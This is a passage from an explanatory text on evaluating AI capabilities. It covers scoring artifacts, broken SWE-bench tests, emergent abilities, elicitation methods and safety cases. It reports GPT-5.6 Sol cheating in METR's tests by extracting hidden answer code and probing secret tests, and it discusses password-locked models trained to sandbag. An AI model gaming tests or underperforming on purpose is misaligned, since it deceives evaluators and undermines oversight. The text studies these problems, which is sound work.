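Asking for Markdown lowered scores by 8.4 points when the program did the marking, but by only 1.2 when the judge did. Lee and colleagues report that the average loss on these problems fell from 10.1 points to 6.6 when they changed the scoring, so about a third of the apparent effect came from the marking. They could have written a separate extraction rule for each format, but those rules might have marked some formats more leniently than others.

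The judge is also one of the ten models that Lee and colleagues tested, and it may make mistakes. But comparing two expressions is much easier than solving the problem, and when they inspected the rejected answers by hand, they found extraction failures, not faulty reasoning. The marking doesn't explain all the accuracy lost when a format is required, because models also lost accuracy on the logic puzzles, where the program only had to find a letter.

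### Hidden tests

Most programming problems have many correct solutions, so automatic graders run the code on tests instead of comparing it with an answer key. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the tests the developers added when they dealt with each one. The model receives the written request and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests. It succeeds only if its code passes all the tests, including older ones that check that nothing else has broken.

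In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for behaviour that wasn't in the problem description. The rest of the 82 had other faults.

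One of the requests is for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to include the data types that programmers have declared. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`. Their tests load this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the request. If a model solves the problem with a function called something else, the tests stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

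Another problem comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its developers fixed three issues with one function at the same time. The model receives a description of only one, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

The developers who wrote these tests had no reason to avoid such problems, because they were checking a change they had just made and their colleagues could read the code and the discussion around it. The tests weren't meant as an exam for someone who had seen neither.

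The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. Those are the most likely to be faulty, because skill doesn't help a model guess a name it hasn't been told. Suppose 50 of 500 problems are faulty, and models fail those 95 per cent of the time. A model that also fails 15 per cent of the sound problems will fail about 115 problems, of which 41 per cent are faulty. A better model that fails only 5 per cent of the sound problems will fail 70, of which 68 per cent are faulty. So as models improve, their remaining failures show less about what they can't do. If the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty, and the best models were failing about 19 per cent of it at the time.

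Some models pass faulty tests because they have memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A pass on a problem like this may only show that the model saw the solution in training, and a failure gives very little evidence about its ability.

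### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five human engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the counts leave out any faults the filter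 missed.

Some of the faults make the tests too easy. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models were already passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if 30 per cent are broken, they passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Copying may also explain some of the passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Simply raising every model's score to correct for the broken tasks would therefore be a mistake.

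These benchmarks score OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI has an interest in finding that failures are the benchmark's fault. It also chose the 138 problems in the first audit based on where its own model failed. However, anyone can check the `get_annotation` example in the public code, and OpenAI also published evidence that makes its own scores less impressive, such as GPT-5.2's memory of the Django change. A better estimate would come from an auditor that doesn't sell models and that also examines a random sample of the problems models usually pass.

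### Near misses and sudden jumps

Even accurate scoring can hide progress if it gives no credit for nearly correct answers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring.

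The reasoning is the same as for slips in a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(whole answer right) = pᴸ

average number of wrong digits = L × (1 − p)

For a five-digit answer, steady improvement in p looks very different under the two measures:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
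|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A short test makes the jump look sharper. If a small model solves one problem in a thousand, it will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures,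 exact match and whether the model preferred the right option in a multiple-choice question.

Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The article also points out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. Both points are fair. Someone who needs the sum can't use 376, but the difference between 376 and −9.34 should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the next, larger model will be able to add.

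Partial credit doesn't remove every jump, however. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three of their tasks with measures that gave partial credit, and the jumps remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes that the choice of measure explains the jumps in some translation tasks and in clock-face arithmetic.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on 12 sets of questions with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the probability that the models gave to the correct option also began to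 rise only at about that point. The multiple-choice format alone doesn't explain the late rise, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition, using different random starting points. The results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the error on each answer's worst token. So some abilities do seem to arrive abruptly. But a score of zero under exact match doesn't show whether a model is one digit off or nowhere near the answer, which an evaluator can easily check by reading the answers.

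### GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule about cheating

Sometimes a model produces the result that the scorer checks for, but whether it passes depends on a rule about how it got there. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep working.

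GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they counted as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data at all. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. From other benchmark scores and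 the general trend, it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

Like a refusal, an attempt at cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving the problem when it may only have found a bug. A failing score is reasonable for judging whether someone could rely on the model's work, but it could badly underestimate what the model can do when it can't cheat. METR could learn more by fixing the bugs and running those tasks again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3 hours may partly reflect how it phrased its tasks.

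More open-ended work may have no hidden tests to exploit, because people have to judge the result. METR published its next set of measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for AI systems in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. How much this shows about the models depends on how often the same staff would consider a human researcher's design useful if they did not know who had written it.

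## Elicitation: how hard to try before a failure counts

When a model fails a fairly scored test, a different prompt, more time, better software or further training may turn the failure into a success. Trying these is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score that better elicitation would reach. Nobody can measure that gap directly, because nobody has tried everything, so evaluators have to decide when to stop.

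### From a new prompt to further training

The easiest thing to change after a failure is the wording of the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They say that a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of questions, and possesses it if it would do so with some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, although anyone able to fine-tune the model could use them.

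Worked examples show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, but they may also show it how to solve the problem. They also don't always help, as Steele and colleagues found when they tested a base model on beliefs about beliefs.

More attempts help when success is partly a matter of luck. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

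A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Fifty failures in a row would be unsurprising for a model with a success rate of a few per cent. A rare success matters more if someone can recognise it. A user can run 50 programs and keep the one that works, but 50 medical diagnoses are of little use if only one is right and nobody knows which.

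Giving a model time to reason usually helps on hard problems, though an agent that checks every step can run out of tokens before it finishes. Tools can make up for a specific weakness, such as poor arithmetic. A better harness can help more, because it also determines what information the model receives and what is kept between steps. Fine-tuning takes the most preparation and is the most likely to teach a model something new.

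### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score measures how efficiently a model solves the games compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gave every model the same simple harness so differences in software would not affect the comparison.

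OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off (compaction). On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

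OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the newer model's scores on a non-public set of games. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. The table shows the scores in per cent at each level of reasoning effort.

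| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than it did at its best in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, so an evaluator who tried only those two settings might have concluded that reasoning doesn't help.

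Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's way of managing its memory. That is close to what customers use, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex have the same two settings. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, where it had to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with that, and using a shared harness allows a comparison between companies. Sol's 7.8 per cent also came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including The Next Web itself, compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 instead.

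The Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, though it is debatable whether keeping notes is part of the ability being tested. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter gives the model a similar memory without giving it any information about the games. Astra could therefore work out nearly all the games, and its lower score in the Standard harness mostly reflects trouble carrying forward what it had worked out.

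ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path, one to handle combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such help.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Astra already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

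### METR's procedure

An evaluator can't build an ideal harness for every test. In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first. METR wrote them mainly for testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. The model should have at least some fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, and a harness that lets it reason in writing, run commands and manage long tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on a development set of tasks kept separate from the final test and sorts the failures by cause.

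Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. METR also lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A trade-off has an easy fix for one task, but the fix might cause trouble elsewhere. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks everything could be told to check less, but might then make more mistakes on other tasks.

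METR suggests identifying spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could notice and correct the mistake. The model should also err consistently in the same direction. If it always assumes tasks are easier than they are, a little training might correct the bias, but if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates their difficulty, it probably can't judge it.

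The evaluator improves the prompts, training and harness until no spurious failures remain on the development set. They should also deal with all other major types of failure, or at least the five most important if new ones keep appearing. In the final test, the evaluator may still repair spurious failures and any trade-offs they chose in advance to repair, but must leave real failures as they are.

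METR allows three kinds of repair. The evaluator can fix the problem and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The third option can inflate the score, because the model might still have failed for another reason after getting past the first problem. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and has 15 spurious failures. If it passes nine of those 15 when they are run again, its score is 49 per cent, but counting all 15 as successes would make it 55 per cent.

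Finally, the evaluator reads every test run that fell short of the best possible score and writes a report explaining what went wrong. The report should also mention warning signs, such as failures on easy tasks, which suggest poor elicitation, or a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the improvements suit only the development tasks. The evaluator must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to show that none exists, since another team that tried a hundred ideas might get lucky. METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team look for an easy improvement.

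The procedure is sensible, but much of it depends on judgement. METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that its categories behave as expected, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In an overview labelled version 0.1, METR also warned that evaluators could overestimate a model's capabilities if they wrongly treat failures as spurious, or underestimate them if they miss failures that are easy to fix.

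Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing scores with and without repairs, much as METR published more than one score when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Readers who disagree with a classification could then see how much it affects the result.

### Testing elicitation on models with a password

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability the evaluator has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made models whose hidden ability was known. They trained each one to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without using the password.

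When the answers were long, as in programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter gives the model much less information than a complete solution does. Fine-tuning on one easily recognisable group of problems could also unlock good performance on others, and it sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password.

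The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but did worse than they did with the password, and adding more such examples did not close the gap. On a task that required explaining mistakes in code, even high-quality examples left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well. The model came very close to its full performance when the examples came from the model it had originally been trained to match.

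Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested reinforcement learning for this case. The model tries different answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This often recovered most of the hidden ability, but only if the model was first trained on good enough examples. If a model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reward. The same problem could arise with a model that is better at a task than any person available to demonstrate it.

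Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used models with ordinary password locks and models with a more robust lock that also disrupted their internal activations when the password was missing. Prompting could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions from both kinds. For programming problems, only further training (fine-tuning) worked on the more robust models. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, did not work well, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning where possible.

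Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that the earlier experiments had used the wrong kind of steering. Instead of pushing the activations in some direction by a fixed amount, they set part of them to the level found when the model answers honestly. They measured success by the share of lost accuracy that each method recovered:

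recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 10 per cent when locked, 90 with the password and 70 after elicitation, the recovery is 75 per cent. These are the ranges for eleven models with ordinary password locks, tested on multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90 to 103% |
| Setting activations to the honest level | 94 to 101% |
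| Setting the same activations to zero | 6 to 101% |
| Adding random noise | 0 to 3% |

Steering can therefore work as well as fine-tuning on such models, but the choice of method matters a lot. An evaluator who tried only noise would have found almost nothing in any of the eleven.

The method did badly on the more robust kind of model. On the version that Le and colleagues built, it slightly lowered accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with Hofstätter and colleagues' success with fine-tuning, though the models and tasks differed. On the original version, a narrow answer format made the ability look more usable than it was. Steering seemed to recover 89 per cent when the software read only the probabilities of the answer letters. But the text the model wrote was often incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35 per cent when Le and colleagues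 counted only coherent answers.

Steering also requires examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator who suspects the model of hiding something may not have. When Le and colleagues obtained these examples without the password, they recovered only about 28 per cent of the lost accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested the method on a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained or told to. The password experiments are good tests of an elicitation method, but a method that passes them may still miss abilities hidden in another way.

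### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model that passes after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning, just as the monkeys that passed the mirror test after weeks of training may not have recognised themselves before it. This is less of a worry with password-locked models, because entering the password shows that the ability was already there. The models that learned from Llama 7B's examples and then surpassed it also can't have got all their ability from those examples. Researchers need some other way to tell whether an ordinary model had the skill before fine-tuning.

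Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model takes in from its training. They begin with how surprising each correct answer is to the model before it trains on that answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. A correct answer to which it gave an even chance costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave about 97 per cent costs 0.05. The excess description length, or EDL, of training on n examples is

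EDL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − n × L

Here s₁ to sₙ are the surprises during the first pass through the examples, and L is the average surprise of new examples after training.

Suppose two models train on 2,000 yes/no questions. Both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end at 0.05 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.05 after one example, so its total loss is 1 + 1,999 × 0.05, or 100.95 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 2,000 questions, which is 100 bits, leaves an EDL of 0.95 bits. The second model's loss stays at 1 bit for 1,000 examples before it drops, which gives an EDL of 950 bits. The two models score the same before and after training, but the first needed a thousandth as much information to improve, so it probably had most of the ability already.

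Memorised training answers don't count as useful information. If the answers are random, a model may memorise them all, but each new answer will still take 1 bit to encode and the expected EDL is zero.

Progress in learning the answer format can be mistaken for a hidden ability emerging. A model that has to begin every answer with "The answer is" will at first assign those words a low probability, then quickly learn to produce them. Its early improvement may therefore show only that it has learned how to phrase its reply. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their discussion of format uses a simplified theoretical model, so it does not show how large the effect is in practice.

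*Bits That Count* applies EDL to language models of different families and sizes. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found something similar by training only small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. Since so few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, most of what the model needed must already have been there.

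These results are good evidence that fine-tuning often reveals more than it teaches, but they don't give a clear boundary between the two. For example, a model might be able to shift letters along the alphabet but not know that a particular code shifts them by three. There are 25 possible shifts, so it needs less than 5 bits to learn the right one. Fine-tuning would elicit the general skill and teach the key, so neither "elicited" nor "taught" fully describes the result. EDL also depends on the training method. Two evaluators can get different values for the same model and data, so any cut-off would have to specify the method.

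In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt instead proposed fine-tuning all models on the same task before comparing them. On two popular benchmarks, newer models had done better than older ones trained with a similar amount of computing. After the same fine-tuning, most of that advantage disappeared, which suggests that it came from more practice at that kind of task. The method makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show what any of the models could do before the extra training.

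### Old models and missing settings

Many published claims about what AI can't do rest on much weaker elicitation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far the tested models were from the best available.

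The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some researchers tested an older model, and others used a small version when a larger one from the same family was available.

The 10.45 points may be an overestimate, because most papers didn't report when the tests took place and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Where their estimate is too late, they may have compared the tested model with one that didn't exist at the time. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful about which model they choose, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

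The missing settings are a more direct problem for anyone interpreting a failure. Of the papers available in full that covered models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 per cent reported whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the study used a small model with no reasoning or web search.

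Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they can't tell how many reported failures would have become successes. They also illustrate how limitations might combine by calculating that if nine settings each preserve 90 per cent of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39 per cent remains. But the effects may not be independent, since a better prompt may make up for a missing tool, and some of the figures they use for real settings also reflect a change of model. Their evidence supports the claim that papers leave out essential information better than it supports any estimate of how much ability the papers missed.

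They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details, which would help readers judge a study, though even a complete report wouldn't make a weak test stronger. They also contrast academic papers with the trend reports of the UK's AI Security Institute, which treat a benchmark result as a snapshot that depends on the model and how evaluators tested it.

### When a company relies on a failure

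Weak elicitation matters most when a developer uses a failed test to justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common type relies on the model's inability to cause the harm in question. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at the UK institute, published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies how a model might contribute to serious harm, chooses tasks that represent those dangers, and shows that the model fails them. It must also argue that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

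Without that last step, the argument makes a model look safer the less effort evaluators put into testing it. Overestimating a model may delay a useful product, but underestimating it could lead to the release of a dangerous one. Safety evaluations can therefore reasonably count some doubtful failures as successes, though doing so would be unfair in a ranking of models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes a similar requirement. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that might pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms. Their efforts should at least match those of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and harness should match the model's expected use.

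This gives evaluators a practical standard for when to stop. If outsiders can only send prompts to a model, the evaluators should try prompts, repeated attempts and good harnesses. If outsiders can download the model, the evaluators should also fine-tune it, since others will. METR's guidelines apply the same reasoning to models that might be stolen or that employees could modify.

The standard gets harder to meet over time because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled without any change to the model. A company that offers a model only through its own service can test it again when better methods appear and restrict access if necessary. A company that has published a model for download can't take it back, so it needs a larger margin of safety before it treats a failed test as evidence that a capability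 is absent.

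## Experimental designs that separate absence from a blocked answer

An evaluator may try many prompts, a better harness and some fine-tuning, and still not know why a model fails. More effort of the same kind may not help. The evaluator needs a different test whose result depends on whether the capability is missing or something is blocking the answer.

### Subjects and questions that should pass

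If subjects known to have the capability (positive controls) fail a test, the test is faulty, and other subjects' failures on it are little evidence that the capability is absent. This check would have revealed the fault in the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. But even if the controls pass, the subject under study may still face an obstacle that the controls don't, as brain-injured patients did in the scans for command following.

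Researchers can also test subjects that ought to fail. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive or habitual response. Inhibitory control depends on the frontal part of the brain, and marmosets with damage there did worse when they had to reach around a barrier for food. This suggests the task measures inhibition, though damage to one region can affect several abilities.

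A matched control gives the same subject a different question, one that has the same format and auxiliary demands as the test but doesn't require the capability. A subject that lacks the capability should pass the control and fail the test, while one blocked by the format should fail both.

Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) came close to this design in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*. They tested 43 great apes every two weeks for a year and a half. In one task, an experimenter hid food in one of two cups and shook the full one, which rattled. In another, the experimenter shook the empty cup, and the ape had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other cup. The apes did better than chance with the rattling cup in all 28 rounds, but with the silent cup they were at chance for most of the first 14. Both tasks used the same cups and the same kind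 of choice, so poor eyesight, clumsy hands or a lack of appetite can't explain the difference.

However, an animal can pass a control for the wrong reason. An ape that always chose the cup the experimenter had just shaken would be right whenever that cup rattled and wrong whenever it was silent. The apes scored too high with the silent cup for all of them to have done this all the time, but some attraction to the shaken cup could have hidden some correct inferences. Guessing between two cups also wins food half the time, so an animal has little reason to think harder. Schubiger and colleagues list studies in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task when a guess was less likely to succeed.

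The apes slowly improved with the silent cup during the last 14 rounds. Practice may have helped them use an inference they could already make, or it may have taught them to avoid a silent cup. An experimenter could find out which by conveying the same information in a new way, such as tipping the empty cup to show that nothing is in it.

### Four scores instead of one

Combining a matched control with a change of format gives four scores. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can combine two facts. Each question mentions ten buildings. One question says that the red key opens the shed and Tom has the red key, then asks which building Tom can open. The model must reply with a JSON object with eight fields, and it does badly.

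The evaluator then writes control questions of the same length that say outright that Tom can open the shed. The model answers both kinds of question twice, once in JSON and once with a single word. These are the percentages of correct answers to expect under each explanation:

| | JSON object | One word |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts needed | 9 if the capability is absent, 18 if the format blocks it | 10 if absent, 85 if blocked |
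| Answer stated outright | 90 if absent, 20 if blocked | 95 either way |

The original test fills only the top left cell, where the model would fail under either explanation. If the model can't combine facts, it will still do well in JSON when the question states the answer, but answering in one word won't help it with questions that require combining facts, where it is guessing among ten buildings. If JSON is the obstacle, the model will fail in JSON even when the question states the answer, and do well on both kinds of question when it can answer in one word.

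There is a third possibility. The model may be able to combine facts and to fill in the form, but not to do both at once. It might then score 20 per cent in the top left cell, 85 in the top right, 90 in the bottom left and 95 in the bottom right. An evaluator who tested only in JSON would see 90 per cent on the control and 20 on the test, and would wrongly conclude that the model can't combine facts. The four scores reveal the mistake. If the two difficulties were independent, then

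expected JSON score = one-word score × (JSON control score / one-word control score)

This gives 85 × 90 / 95, or about 81 per cent, far above the 20 per cent observed. When the format blocks the answer, the formula gives 85 × 20 / 95, or about 18 per cent, which matches the table. Fan suggests that brackets and field names use up capacity GPT-4o-mini needs for mathematics, which is a claim of this third kind.

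The scores are informative only if the questions can't be answered by a shortcut. If the right building were always the last one mentioned, a model could score 85 per cent with one-word answers without combining anything.

### Practice for people and none for models

When a study compares two kinds of subject, both need equal instructions and practice. Otherwise, a difference in scores may reflect a difference in preparation. The best-documented example is a comparison on nested grammar, which Lampinen challenged. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...", the outer verb, "are", has to agree with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", with "man".

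Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested a recurrent network, an older type of language model, on Italian sentences with one clause nested inside another. Their matched controls had two clauses in a row, as in "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows ...". Up to the inner verb, the two kinds of sentence differed by a single word. On the nested sentences, the model usually got the inner verb wrong when the two subjects differed in number and other words separated the inner subject from its verb. It made almost no errors on the controls, so distance alone didn't cause the failure.

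They also tested 61 Italian students, who saw one word every half second and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. The students practised on 40 sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and after every sentence the screen showed whether they had been right. Even so, they did only slightly better than chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences (p = 0.028).

In a second study, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested Transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In English, these models were close to perfect on short nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". Adding three words between "man" and "holds" lowered their scores on the inner verb to below chance for some combinations of singular and plural nouns. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models'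 handling of syntax was brittle compared with people's, but the models had received no instructions, practice or feedback.

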